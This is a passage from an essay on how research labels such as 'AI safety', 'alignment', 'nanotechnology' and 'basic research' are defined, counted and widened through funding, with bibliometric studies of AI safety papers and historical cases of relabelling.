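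Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how separate the safety and ethics communities are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list included "existential risk" and "corrigibility", but also "testing", "validation" and "honesty". On a test set of papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the papers that weren't about safety.

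Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model read the 11,831 papers that contained a keyword and remove those that weren't mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. In the archive of language-processing papers, the model removed almost two thirds of the keyword matches, so counting keywords alone would have given nearly three times as many papers as met their standard. They defined safety research broadly, as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended.

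Because the two teams searched many of the same conferences, Silva and Oduro could check how their own method had classified Roytburg and Miller's papers. It also classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but the two teams agreed on only 27% of the safety papers. The matched papers included 2,226 from Roytburg and Miller's combined safety and explainability category, and how many of those count as safety depends on whose definition is used.

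| What counts as safety | Papers |
|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro's safety class | about 580 |
| Their safety class plus reliability and explainability | about 1,320 |
| Roytburg and Miller's definition | 2,226 |

Including reliability and explainability more than doubles the count in the same collection of papers. Silva and Oduro's method had classed most of the remaining 900 or so papers as general machine learning. They think these papers use safety terms in another sense, for instance to describe a learning program that is cautious about unfamiliar actions.

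Silva and Oduro don't give yearly counts for reliability papers, so it's unclear how the broader definition would change the rise since 2020, though the rise would probably look flatter. People were working on robustness and explanation well before chatbots, so including that work would increase the small early totals by a larger proportion than the recent ones.

All of these researchers have a stake in where the boundary of AI safety goes. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety neglects racial harm, and they use a definition that puts most research on bias under ethics. They acknowledge that this makes some of their results true by construction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for an inclusive idea of safety and searched for papers with inclusive terms, while Roytburg and Miller want the safety and ethics communities to unite. These views don't make the counts wrong, and all of the researchers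 describe their methods openly enough for a reader to see how a different choice would have changed the result. But someone who quotes one of the totals as the size of the field is also taking a side on where the boundary goes.

### What alignment papers try to align

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, looked at the term "alignment". They started with 37,260 entries from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing. The letters "align" appeared in 3,344 abstracts. Machine translation researchers also publish in this archive, so many of those abstracts had nothing to do with how chatbots behave.

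Dönmez and Falenska kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven keywords, which also included "value", "moral", "feedback" and "prefer". They had a program group these by topic, discarded the groups on subjects such as translation and medicine, and gave the remaining 790 titles and abstracts to three master's students in computational linguistics. The students judged that 497 of the papers were about alignment. Even if all 497 contained "align", they would be less than 15% of the abstracts that do. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the students never saw alignment papers that matched only one keyword. Still, counting the word in this archive would overstate the amount of alignment research several times over.

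The students had similar training and the same written guide, but at first they disagreed quite often about whether a paper was about alignment at all, even before considering what kind of alignment it was. On a first batch of 50 papers, the average kappa between pairs of students was 0.55 for this judgement. After they discussed their disagreements and received further instructions, it rose to 0.80 on the next 50.

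Dönmez and Falenska were mainly interested in sociotechnical alignment, by which they mean making an AI system's behaviour socially desirable. They set aside 206 purely technical papers and ten that involved images or other media, and analysed the remaining 281. The students noted which behaviour each paper was trying to produce, and could give a paper more than one label. After Dönmez and Falenska had merged similar labels, the most common were:

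- underspecified (69 papers)
- safety (62)
- culture (33)
- social and demographic groups (32)
- personalisation (31)
- morals and ethics (26)
- factual accuracy (22)

One paper in the collection was about humour and one was about length, which made them the closest to the emoji and word-count examples. Such cases are rare, at least in this archive, though people who complain about the spread of "alignment" like to cite them. Many more papers are about aligning a chatbot with a user's tastes, a country's customs or the facts. Nearly all of that work is an addition by Soares's baseline, but all of it is ordinary alignment research by Xiao and Zhu's.

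About a quarter of the papers were "underspecified", meaning that the abstract didn't clearly say what behaviour the researchers wanted. Some of these papers may be vague because the researchers used a fashionable word without much thought. Others may be vague because they present a general method for training a model on people's preferences, whatever those happen to be, as 75 of the 281 papers mainly did. Such a method could make a chatbot safer, funnier or briefer. The aim test gives no clear answer for these papers, because the aim depends on who uses the method.

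These figures cover only the years after "alignment" became popular, so they don't show how the mix has changed. The keywords also affected the proportions, because a search that includes "moral" and "value" will find more papers on those topics than one that includes, say, "deception".

### New research or a new name?

Two of the five possible explanations for a rise can't account for much of the increase Silva and Oduro found. They used a language model partly because it can tell from context whether "alignment" refers to a system's values or to matching up images. They also applied the same definition to every year, so a widening definition couldn't have produced the increase. The remaining explanations are real growth, redirection and relabelling.

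The counts can't distinguish between these three. Suppose a researcher spent 2020 finding tiny changes to a photograph that make a program mistake a cat for a toaster, and 2025 finding strings of text that make a chatbot ignore its rules. Silva and Oduro's rules classify the first project as reliability and the second as safety. The mathematics might be much the same, but the system and the possible harm are different. This looks like redirection, although the researcher might say that nothing important had changed. Silva and Oduro's total would rise by one paper whether it came from this researcher or from a newcomer who changed careers after reading *Superintelligence*.

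Some of the growth could also come from research moving to conferences from other venues. Much early work on superintelligence appeared in reports and online posts, as did Yudkowsky's and Christiano's definitions of alignment. None of the four studies covers the forums systematically, and Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. If someone who would have posted a result on LessWrong in 2020 submitted a similar one to a conference in 2025, the count would rise without any increase in research.

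One approach would be to check what individual authors had worked on before. Roytburg and Miller have data on authors, though they used it to study collaboration. In their network, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between two people on the same side, safety with safety or ethics with ethics. If many ethics researchers had moved to safety, one might expect more links between the two sides.

However, the figure is less informative than it seems. The network contained 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and just over half of them (2,328) counted as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if every author in the calculation belongs to one of two sides. So Roytburg and Miller almost certainly either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, although these authors would be the most useful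 for detecting a move from one label to the other. The gap between the communities also looks modest by another of their measures. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors.

A more basic problem with using these studies to measure a label's spread is that they mostly count research that fits a definition, whether or not it uses the label. Silva and Oduro count a paper on the inner workings of a small language model as a safety paper even if its authors have never described their work that way.

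For each of the 254 papers substantially about race, Silva and Oduro had the model record whether the abstract described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics, regardless of how it had classified the paper. Only three abstracts used the vocabulary of safety, alone or with that of ethics. Even papers showing that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English described the problem as one of ethics, although such filters are meant to make chatbots safer. Governments and some researchers now include bias in their definitions of AI safety, but people who study racial bias had rarely described it as a safety problem in their abstracts.

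## How funding draws existing work under a new name

When a funder sets money aside for AI safety, researchers whose work has never been called AI safety have a reason to start calling it that. Counting papers can't show whether they also change what they do, so their work has to be compared with what they were doing before the money arrived. The best-documented cases come from older fields, especially nanotechnology.

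### From a promise to a programme

In Rip and Voß's account of umbrella terms, scientists promise funders that research funded now will eventually help with something society cares about. They try to guess what is on the political agenda and adjust their proposals to fit, nearly always changing the terminology and sometimes the content.

Funding officials have to justify their budgets, so they look for promising fields they can connect to a public interest, and occasionally they help create a field. Research councils, which pass government money on to scientists, also have to make the case for science to the government. In 2009 the UK's councils presented nanotechnology as one of ten "Grand Challenges", with an estimate that products using it would contribute $1 trillion to the global economy by 2015.

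An umbrella term emerges when researchers and policymakers can use the same name for different purposes. A chemist can use "nanotechnology" for the molecules she already makes, and a minister can use it for the industries he hopes to attract. They don't have to agree on exactly what it means, and a precise definition might even make the term less useful to them.

A large programme can then establish the term. Rip and Voß call this "clinching" and note that people can recognise it only in hindsight. It doesn't always happen. In their other main case, sustainability research, the terms "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" were still competing when they wrote in 2013.

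Once funding is available under a label, more people join the field and found centres, journals and degree courses. They also start to argue about which work the label covers and which is central, because whoever settles the definition has some power over the money. Later, funders begin to ask for what they were promised, and they use the label to demand practical results, though it once protected researchers from such demands.

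A promise can keep attracting investment even after projects based on it fail. Rip and Voß mention Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway" of the early 1990s. Government agencies and cities invested in projects under that name. When the projects failed, the agencies and cities blamed the particular circumstances and invested in more.

### Nanotechnology before and after 2000

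The engineer Norio Taniguchi coined "nanotechnology" in 1974 for machining surfaces with extreme precision. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Eric Drexler made the word famous with *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book about building things atom by atom. Many scientists working at that scale saw little need for the label and were content to call their work materials science or chemistry. Switzerland, Germany and Sweden had funding programmes by the mid-1990s, but these covered specific topics within existing fields. A British programme from the late 1980s used the general name, but industry took little interest.

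In 1997 Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, organised a meeting to bring together work scattered across government agencies. A working group met throughout 1998 and developed the plan that became the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Roco talked about nanotechnology as a whole and said it would bring a third industrial revolution. In June 1999 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told a congressional committee that somebody bold needed to "put a flag in the ground". President Clinton announced the initiative in early 2000.

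Rip and Voß think scientists joined in partly for the money and partly because they shared some of Roco's hopes. After the announcement, scientists emphasized nanotechnology more in their proposals, and research centres put the word in their names, as some had already begun to do.

Other countries compared their spending with that of the United States and argued that they had to keep up. They competed on funding rather than results. Major innovations were slow to arrive, and venture capitalists started to withdraw after the enthusiasm of the early and mid-2000s.

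Specialist journals multiplied too. The first one devoted entirely to the nanoscale appeared in July 1990, and there were 18 by 1998. By 2010 publishers had launched 165, of which 142 were still running. This growth is good evidence that the label had become valuable, but much weaker evidence of new research, because a surface scientist could send a nanotechnology journal a paper she would once have sent to a surface science journal. But a journal needs editors, reviewers and a steady supply of papers, so it can help sustain a field after the excitement has passed.

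By the late 2000s, politicians wanted value for money. A Dutch programme that began in 2003 had presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on studying the possible risks of nanotechnology. Physicists and chemists had by then received several years of funding under the nanotechnology label, with fairly few conditions, before anyone asked them to change direction.

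### What changed besides the name

In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, Jones (2011) writes that many existing fields could adapt the ways they already described themselves to fit nanotechnology, and that the new money gave them a clear incentive to do so. Jones is a physicist who worked on nanotechnology and advised a national funding agency, and he warns that his observations aren't based on systematic study.

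Manufacturers, for example, had long used titanium dioxide powder as a white pigment. Gradual improvements in controlling particle size and coating the particles made the powder useful in sunscreens, which people then hailed as an early application of nanotechnology. Materials scientists could draw on even older work, such as A. A. Griffith's 1920 finding that thin glass fibres were stronger than thick ones. People could apply the new name without misdescribing this work, because the particles and fibres did owe their properties to very small structures.

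Jones also explains why such different fields were willing to share a name. Some had little to show for their large promises. Researchers in molecular electronics hoped to build circuits out of single molecules, and the physicist John Hopfield complained in 1992 that their field had "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment". Other fields had useful products, such as stain-resistant trousers, but no glamour. Sharing a label made molecular computers seem more credible and the trousers more exciting. Fields can therefore benefit from sharing a label even while they compete for the money it attracts.

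In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones discusses a question from some social scientists, who asked whether everyone would have gone back to being chemists and physicists if nanotechnology funding had dried up. He first thought that scientists would relabel their work to suit the next fashion and carry on as before. On reflection, he thought two things had really changed. Scientists had become used to working with people from other disciplines, and they had started to put less value on testing theories and more on making "gizmos", small devices that do something.

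The label may not have caused either change. In his chapter, Jones suggests that physicists developed a taste for gizmos partly because universities were becoming more interested in patents, and a device is easier to patent than a theory. A 1980 American law had encouraged universities to own and sell their inventions, and physicists could see colleagues in biotechnology getting rich. If this is right, many physicists would have started making gizmos anyway, and "nanotechnology" was a convenient name for work they were already moving towards.

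Battard (2014), in *Policy Makers’ Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline*, found something similar in Ireland, which began funding nanotechnology in 2001. He studied six research teams and concluded that policymakers had partly reshaped laboratories and other physical aspects of science to suit nanotechnology. They had much less effect on how scientists identified themselves and thought about their problems, which still depended on their established disciplines. This fits Jones's view that the older fields never merged. It also suggests a limit to the interdisciplinary work Jones describes, since a chemist and a physicist can share a laboratory for years and still disagree about what makes a good question.

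Jones doesn't accept the more cynical story that Drexler had a grand vision and ordinary scientists stole his word to fund dull research. He thinks it wrongly treats scientists as a single group, when a dozen or so fields were negotiating over who owned nanotechnology. But his own account is consistent with a lot of relabelling. The cynical story is wrong mainly about who originally owned the word and whether the research was worth funding.

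### Who qualifies for the money?

How much relabelling a programme attracts depends a lot on its rules. *Research councils facing new science and technology* (Van der Most and van der Meulen, 2010) uses documents and 25 interviews to compare how research councils in Finland, Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands responded to nanotechnology between 1990 and 2008.

Finland's first nanotechnology programme, in 1997, deliberately used a very broad definition because the funders wanted proposals from different disciplines. It covered the science and engineering of structures from about 1 to 1,000 nanometres, the largest of which are about the size of a bacterium. As a result, many chemists and biologists qualified without changing their research.

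The next Finnish programme, FinNano, was much stricter. Under its rules, small size wasn't enough, and traditional research in chemistry, physics or the life sciences didn't by itself count as nanoscience. Projects had to focus on new properties and functions, and at least two research groups had to apply together. The funders probably wrote these rules because they expected applicants to submit their old projects. The rules made relabelling harder, because a chemist now had to find a partner and argue that she was studying something new. Relabelling was still possible, since applicants can nearly always find something new to say about their work, and reviewers then have to decide whether to believe them.

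In Norway, the definition of nanotechnology depended on who had already secured funding. The University of Oslo wanted support for materials research and organised a national consortium to ask for it. After the research council turned it down, the consortium went to the science ministry, which agreed to pay. The council then merged this money with a nanotechnology programme it was already planning. The programme defined nanotechnology as a set of techniques for designing functional materials, and one of its themes was "other functional materials". A later phase used a more common definition and focused less on materials.

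The Swiss case shows that starting from existing work can be sensible, even when it looks like relabelling. A group of researchers had a programme on the physics and chemistry of surfaces that was ending, and they wanted another. They got one on "nanosciences", which ran from 1995 to 1999 and had subfields such as nano-chemistry, nano-optics and nano-electronics. The programme's planners thought that projects with no basis in an established field might be badly defined or produce results that nobody could reproduce. They hoped that researchers would start from what they knew and that their work would gradually converge as they used the same new microscopes.

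Some researchers take up a label before they get money for it, and funders can follow them. Around 1996, three Dutch groups turned their research towards nanotechnology, but their first large proposal failed. Late in 2003, a consortium that included them won about €95 million over five years from a government fund financed by natural gas revenue. The research council's physics division, which had spent only €3 million on nanotechnology in 2002, made it a priority in 2004, partly because researchers had found a way to get money without the council.

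### Warren Weaver's four names

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for biology in the 1930s is a different case because the funder did the renaming. Warren Weaver directed the foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 and wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. According to *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976), Weaver called his programme "vital processes", "psychobiology", "experimental biology" and "molecular biology" at different times, but "the idea behind it was constant".

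The names helped Weaver deal with his trustees, who were under pressure during the Depression to fund work of obvious use to society. One of them wanted to spend much of the available money on studying crime. "Psychobiology" connected Weaver's programme with the foundation's research on psychiatry and the brain, which made it easier to defend. In 1934 the trustees urged him to replace "vital processes" with "experimental biology". In 1938 he coined "molecular biology", which, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, described work the foundation had already been supporting.

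Weaver's aim could fairly be called "constant", but some of what he funded changed. In 1937 the foundation moved hormones, nutrition and sex research to its medical division, and as the economy recovered Weaver put more money into chemistry. By the time he started using the term "molecular biology", the programme was more about molecules than it had been in 1933.

People in and around the foundation knew that a funder's interests could attract insincere applicants. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who later became its president, warned in 1934 that "plenty of institutions" would "develop a zeal" for any subject the foundation announced an interest in. Simon Flexner ran the separate Rockefeller Institute for medical research and chaired a committee that reviewed Weaver's programme. He thought some projects had been designed to fit Weaver's scheme rather than because they were likely to work. Flexner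 opposed the programme, so he may have been too quick to suspect this.

Weaver's own assessment is better evidence because it went against his interests. He admitted in 1936 that a considerable part of the money had increased the quantity of research in his chosen fields without significantly changing its nature or quality. That money paid for more research, so this isn't quite relabelling. But it hadn't redirected the research, even though the programme was three years old and its purpose was to change biology.

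The redirection came later, at least in biochemistry. Kohler describes a new generation of biochemists in the late 1930s, many of them from Weaver's programme, who knew how to trace chemicals through the body with isotopes and separate large molecules in very fast centrifuges. Weaver's typical grant funded a specific project for three years, at about $6,700 a year. He looked for suitable people himself and often discreetly influenced what they proposed. He also passed over most established American biochemists. According to *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, he funded physicists, chemists and mathematicians who were willing to take up biological questions.

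Historians disagree about how much the Rockefeller Foundation mattered to molecular biology. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular* (García Deister, 2011) discusses the historian Pnina Abir-Am's argument that the foundation sped up the life sciences' shift towards molecules but didn't directly produce the molecular biology that emerged in the 1960s. If Abir-Am is right, the later field took its name from Weaver but was otherwise not much influenced by him.

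### Why relabelling comes first

Suppose a chemist is applying for a grant worth $300,000 to her. She could apply under her field's old name, rewrite the proposal to fit a fashionable new programme, or change what she studies. The numbers in this example are invented.

Under the old name, her proposal has a 15% chance of being funded. Rewriting it would take about a week, which would cost her $3,000, and would raise the chance to 20%. If she instead proposed exactly the work the new programme is meant to fund, the chance would be 40%, but if she won, she would have to spend $200,000 worth of time and money on new skills and equipment.

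| Choice | Chance of a grant | Gain if she wins | Cost of rewriting | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old name | 15% | $300,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Relabel the work | 20% | $300,000 | $3,000 | $57,000 |
| Change field | 40% | $100,000 | $3,000 | $37,000 |

Relabelling existing work is a researcher's best choice even though it improves her chances of winning funding by only five percentage points, because it takes so little effort. Changing field is the worst choice, although it makes her far more likely to win. She can rewrite a proposal in days but might need years to learn a new field, so even when both happen, the new names will show up first.

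Rejecting relabelled work does not necessarily lead researchers to change field. Suppose reviewers become good at spotting it, and her chance with a relabelled proposal falls to 5%. Her best option is then to keep the old name and ignore the programme, which is still worth more to her than changing field. She would change field only if the old name became less rewarding as well. If its success rate fell to 10%, for example because the money for the new programme came out of the ordinary budget, keeping the old name would be worth $30,000 and changing field would be worth $37,000.

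The advantage of relabelling also shrinks as other people do it. If so many join that her chance under the new name drops to 16%, the extra percentage point is worth exactly the $3,000 she spends on rewriting. But she may still have to relabel if her chance under the old name falls too. Suppose the old name now gives her only a 10% chance, while the crowded new programme gives her a 12% chance if she relabels and a 30% chance if she changes field. Relabelling is her best choice again, but her expected gain is $33,000, less than the $45,000 she started with. At that point researchers use the label because they would do worse without it, and a survey of their proposals would greatly overstate how much they care about the programme's aims.

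A doctoral student who hasn't specialised yet has much less to lose by changing field than a professor with a laboratory full of equipment. So we would expect actual changes of research direction to begin mostly with newcomers, while established researchers relabel their existing work.

### How much it costs to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on the cost of redirecting research. The US National Institutes of Health funds a lot of research that scientists propose themselves, but it also announces competitions on topics it chooses. Scientists whose work is far from the announced topic have to change more to enter. Myers used scientists' responses to these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to make up for that change.

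Myers found that it takes a substantial amount of money to move scientists to even marginally different topics. The abstract of his 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of moving a scientist by one standard deviation at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a usual level of about $333,000. Myers called a move of this size "a qualitatively small difference". The abstract of the published version doesn't repeat these numbers. A summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) gives a lower price, an award about 65% larger than the scientist could have expected without changing topic. The two figures may well describe moves of different sizes, but either is far more than the cost of rewriting a proposal.

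ACSH also reports that many of the researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended. A funder who wants to change a field permanently would therefore have to keep paying or change what the next generation learns.

Targeted funding may still be worth the money. Myers estimates that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. This is a bit like what Weaver did. Part of the benefit comes from who applies rather than from how much they change their research.

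Myers's results help explain why relabelling is tempting, but they don't show how often it happens, because a scientist who finds it too hard to change topics can either relabel her work or decide not to apply. Interviews are better at showing how researchers respond to funding. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made outside money more important. The physicists had strategies for choosing which funds to apply for and for adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries because funding conditions differed, and they also differed between top scientists and everyone else.

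Laudel found that this adaptation affected the content and quality of the physicists' research, not only its vocabulary. Serrano Velarde's *The Way We Ask for Money* (2018) also reviews research suggesting that researchers who have to compete for funds tend to fit their agendas to the available programmes and avoid risky projects. These findings are compatible with Myers even though the researchers do change what they study, because someone can drop a risky experiment or add a popular material to her list of samples without leaving her field. Many of the changes that follow new funding are probably of this kind, larger than a new title but smaller than a new research direction.

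### Money for AI safety

Parts of Rip and Voß's sequence are easy to recognise in AI. Researchers worried about superintelligence offered a warning rather than a promise, but it had a similar effect once chatbots had made governments nervous, and both researchers and governments could use the word "safety". The British government's 2023 summit, with its broad list of harms, could be the clinching event. The number of safety papers rose sharply the year after, but chatbots had just given researchers something new to study, so the timing doesn't show that money or official attention caused the increase.

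In AI, as in nanotechnology, a funder's eligibility rules matter more than the programme's title. Christiano's funding note was a little like FinNano's rules. It asked for work that advanced alignment more than AI in general, so a researcher who was making chatbots more useful couldn't qualify just by adding a paragraph about catastrophe. But a funder who adopted Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would accept a long-running privacy project unchanged. The privacy researchers would be relabelling their work without misleading anyone.

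Redirecting research is probably cheaper in AI than in the biomedical fields that Myers studied. Someone who moves from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots can keep much of their mathematics and use similar computers. If changing field cost the researcher in the invented example $30,000 instead of $200,000, it would be her best choice by a wide margin, with an expected gain of $105,000. So AI safety may well have less pure relabelling than nanotechnology did, and more moves to nearby topics.

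The mix of safety papers fits reasonably well with the idea that funding draws existing work under a new name. Work on attacking, defending and testing chatbots, which is close to what many machine learning researchers already did, grew enormously. Agent foundations, which requires quite different skills, hardly grew. Other explanations are possible, including that most researchers don't find agent foundations promising.

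A better test would compare a group's first successful safety proposal with the last proposal it wrote before the money was available. If the experiments are the same and only the introduction differs, the group has relabelled its work. If the experiments are new, the group's work is worth checking again after the grant ends, because many of Myers's scientists had gone back to their old interests by then.

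## How institutions fix and widen a label

A grant usually ends after a few years, but an institute, conference track or budget line can last for decades. The people who run it must keep deciding what belongs under its label, and they often look at what they accepted before.

Suppose the organisers of a machine learning conference add "safety" to the subject areas on their submission form without defining it. One author selects it for a paper on classifying blurred photographs, because a self-driving car might have a dirty camera. The organisers aren't sure the paper belongs, but they send it to two safety reviewers, who like it. The next year, five people submit papers on blurred photographs, and two of them don't mention cars. The organisers recruit reviewers from the previous year's authors, so one of the safety reviewers now works on blurred photographs. Within a few years the topic is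 an ordinary part of the safety track, although nobody decided to widen the label.

Institutions can widen a label in other ways. Leaders may broaden a mandate to keep the support of people who want different things. Officials may have to put every project into some category, even if it fits none well. Staff who join an institution with a new label bring skills and unfinished projects from their previous jobs. "Basic research", for example, began as a term for persuading governments and became a category in official statistics under these pressures.

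### "Basic research" as a promise

In the early twentieth century, American scientists often defended their work as "pure science", which suggested knowledge for its own sake. Managers of industrial laboratories wanted new knowledge that would eventually be useful, and many preferred the term "fundamental research". Kaldewey and Schauz, who study the language of science policy, found "basic research" in 14 articles in the journal *Science* and its supplement between 1921 and 1930, and in 51 over the next ten years.

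The term "basic research" became much more important after 1945, when the engineer and government adviser Vannevar Bush wrote a report asking the US government to fund it. Bush defined it as "research performed without thought of practical ends", but he also argued that it would lead to better health, more jobs and stronger defences. Kaldewey and Schauz (2017) write in *"The Politics of Pure Science" Revisited* that the term promised both usefulness and autonomy. Scientists could support it because they wanted to choose their own problems, and politicians because they wanted results. Big companies also liked the idea, since universities could take on projects that were too risky for industry. The president of the chemical company DuPont called basic research a "technological savings account" for industry.

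In West Germany, the label "basic research" helped existing institutes keep their prestige. The Max Planck Society succeeded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, whose institutes had been admired for practical research and had worked with industry and the military, including under the Nazis. According to Schauz and Kaldewey, in *Why Do Concepts Matter in Science Policy?*, people at the new society invented a long tradition of basic research, which made its science look independent of politics. They could do this because the concept was vague. The label changed how people described the institutes' past, but it may not have changed the institutes' later work.

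### "Basic research" as a category

At first, people who surveyed research let respondents define it. For a 1920 directory of American industrial laboratories, the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, used a "liberal interpretation" of research and let each firm apply it (Godin 2007). The directory was adequate for finding laboratories, but researchers who later used it for statistics complained that the loose definition limited their accuracy.

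"Basic research" was defined before anyone measured it, but its meaning later changed. In 1934 the British biologist Julian Huxley used "background research" for work with no practical objective and "basic research" for work with a distant one. In 1945 Vannevar Bush defined basic research much as Huxley had defined background research, so by Huxley's definitions the label had moved to different work. In 1947 the President's Scientific Research Board gave "background research" a new meaning, the systematic collection of facts for later research to use.

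Bush also wanted to say how much the country spent on basic research. He counted all research at colleges and universities as basic, and all research in industry and government as applied. By this rule, a professor testing weed killers was doing basic research, but a telephone company's physicist studying crystals was doing applied research. An appendix to his report estimated more carefully that 70% of university research, 15% of government research and 5% of industrial research was pure, but it didn't explain where these numbers came from.

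Later surveys used other definitions, and their results varied a lot.

| Source | What counted as basic research | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, 1945 | All college and university research | About 14% |
| President's Scientific Research Board, 1947 | "Fundamental" research | About 4% |
| Harvard Business School, published 1953 | A planned search for new knowledge, with or without an application in mind | 8%, in industry only |
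| National Science Foundation, published 1962 | Research to advance knowledge, without specific commercial objectives | 9.1% |

These figures don't form a trend, because they cover different years and, in one case, only part of the economy. The shares would have differed even if American laboratories had done the same work throughout. For example, the Harvard survey would have counted a planned search for a better battery material as basic research if it was meant to produce new knowledge. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would have counted it as applied if the company had a particular product in mind.

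The NSF measured basic research partly because of a political bargain. The government's Bureau of the Budget doubted that basic research deserved federal money, but it accepted the new foundation's autonomy in return for regular evaluations of what the government was spending. The NSF therefore both funded basic research and decided what counted as basic research in the national statistics.

A similar decision put "development" into "research and development" (R&D). Some economists objected that turning an invention into a product often took adjustment rather than discovery. In 1965 David Novick of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed counting development separately from research. Godin writes that the critics lost because development was so important to industry, the military and science policy. In the NSF's figures, development accounted for 68.3% of R&D spending, so a politician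 who quoted the total as support for science was mostly counting development.

### One project, several classifications

In June 1963 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to measure R&D. The resulting manual is still the international guide, and it made countries' figures easier to compare. It also allowed "basic research" to include much work with a practical purpose. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* has a category called "oriented basic research", which covers companies' research on fuel cells for the next generation of technology. It also covers public nanotechnology programmes, which governments had often justified by the industries they would create.

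Godin traces this category to Huxley's idea of basic research with a distant practical aim. The manual separates it from "pure basic research", which is done without seeking economic or social benefits, but counts both as basic. So the label Bush made famous again covered work that his definition excludes. This was an expansion relative to Bush's definition, but it restored the earlier meaning Huxley had given the label.

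Official definitions of basic research still differ. *Definitions of Research and Development*, from the US government's science statistics office (NCSES), compiles them. The current OECD definition excludes research with any particular application in view. The US business survey excludes only research with "specific immediate commercial applications", so a company could include research that it expects to use in ten years. Federal agencies preparing their budgets may include research with broad applications in mind, such as studying how plant genomes change, but not work on improving the genome of one crop.

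What counts as R&D also depends on which institution defines it. Under the American tax rules that NCSES reproduces, research costs include a lawyer's fees for a patent application. Under the accounting standards, legal work on patent applications typically isn't R&D. A company can therefore report different amounts to the tax office and to its shareholders while following both sets of rules. The National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005) describes an attempt to explain why companies' figures in the NSF survey differed from those they gave to the financial regulator. The researchers interviewed a few firms about their definitions but could not explain the differences precisely because the survey data were confidential.

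A classification can also affect what researchers are allowed to do. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the US Navy paid for a lot of oceanography. The oceanographers considered a study of the sea floor basic research as long as it didn't expressly serve the development of naval technology. The navy also considered whether the results would be useful in its operations, as a map of the sea floor would be, so the two sides could classify the same study differently. Kaldewey and Schauz explain that the classification mattered for secrecy, because scientists could use the label "basic research" to resist restrictions on their work.

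### Why funding totals are misleading

Governments often want to know how much is spent on a new field. *Just how difficult can it be counting up R&D funding* (2013) uses biotechnology to show why estimates are unreliable. The OECD has a standard definition of biotechnology, which includes applying science and technology to living organisms. Read literally, this could cover the development of stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. The OECD therefore recommends publishing a list of techniques along with the definition, but member countries often use their own definitions.

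Companies are the largest source of research money, and many don't know how much they spend on a particular technology. In Britain in 2008–09, private firms spent £8.9 billion on health research, the public sector spent £1.5 billion, and charities spent £1.1 billion. A drug company knows how much a laboratory costs to run, but the laboratory may work on several technologies at once. When one researcher asked companies how much they spent on "orphan drugs", which treat rare diseases, they said they wouldn't know how to separate that spending from the rest.

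Public funders keep better records, but they choose categories for their own reasons. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reports spending in categories that Congress and federal agencies have asked for over the years. In 2011 it had categories for both stem cells and regenerative medicine, which overlap, and none for medical devices. Gene therapy falls entirely within biotechnology, so adding the two totals would count every gene therapy grant twice. A new field may not appear until somebody asks for a category, which is also why the earlier NIH figures on oncogenes are hard to interpret.

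Projects can also move between "basic" and "applied", or from one subject to another, when funding policy changes, even if the experiments stay the same. Sometimes research proves useful in a different field from the one it began in. One HIV drug began as a failed cancer drug, so its funding would be classified as cancer research at the start but might be classified as HIV research later.

Measuring research spending carefully takes a lot of time. One team spent several weeks interviewing scientists, searching for papers and tracing funders to find out how much Britain spent in a single year on research into complex trauma, a field that received perhaps £15 million. An advantage of counting papers and patents instead is that people independent of the funder classify them. But such counts measure research output rather than spending, and they also depend heavily on definitions, as the counts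 of safety papers show.

Spending on AI safety would be at least as hard to add up. When a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a crime, it is also making a product it can sell. It could reasonably count all the training costs as safety spending, or only the extra cost of teaching the chatbot to refuse. If a company doubled its reported safety spending, readers would need to know which method it used each year before concluding that it was doing more safety research.

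### When institutions narrow a label

A category can also exclude work that once seemed to belong. After the First World War, the managers of American industrial laboratories promoted "organised" and "systematic" research. A 1940 government report contrasted modern laboratories with earlier independent inventors, whose efforts it described as random. In 1953 the NSF made "systematic" part of its definition of R&D, and the OECD did the same in 1970.

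Godin argues that "systematic" first meant using a scientific method and later came to mean working in a research institution. He connects this change to the limits of surveys, since companies with laboratories are easier to reach than people who experiment in garages. In his view, the main result was that official statistics undercounted research.

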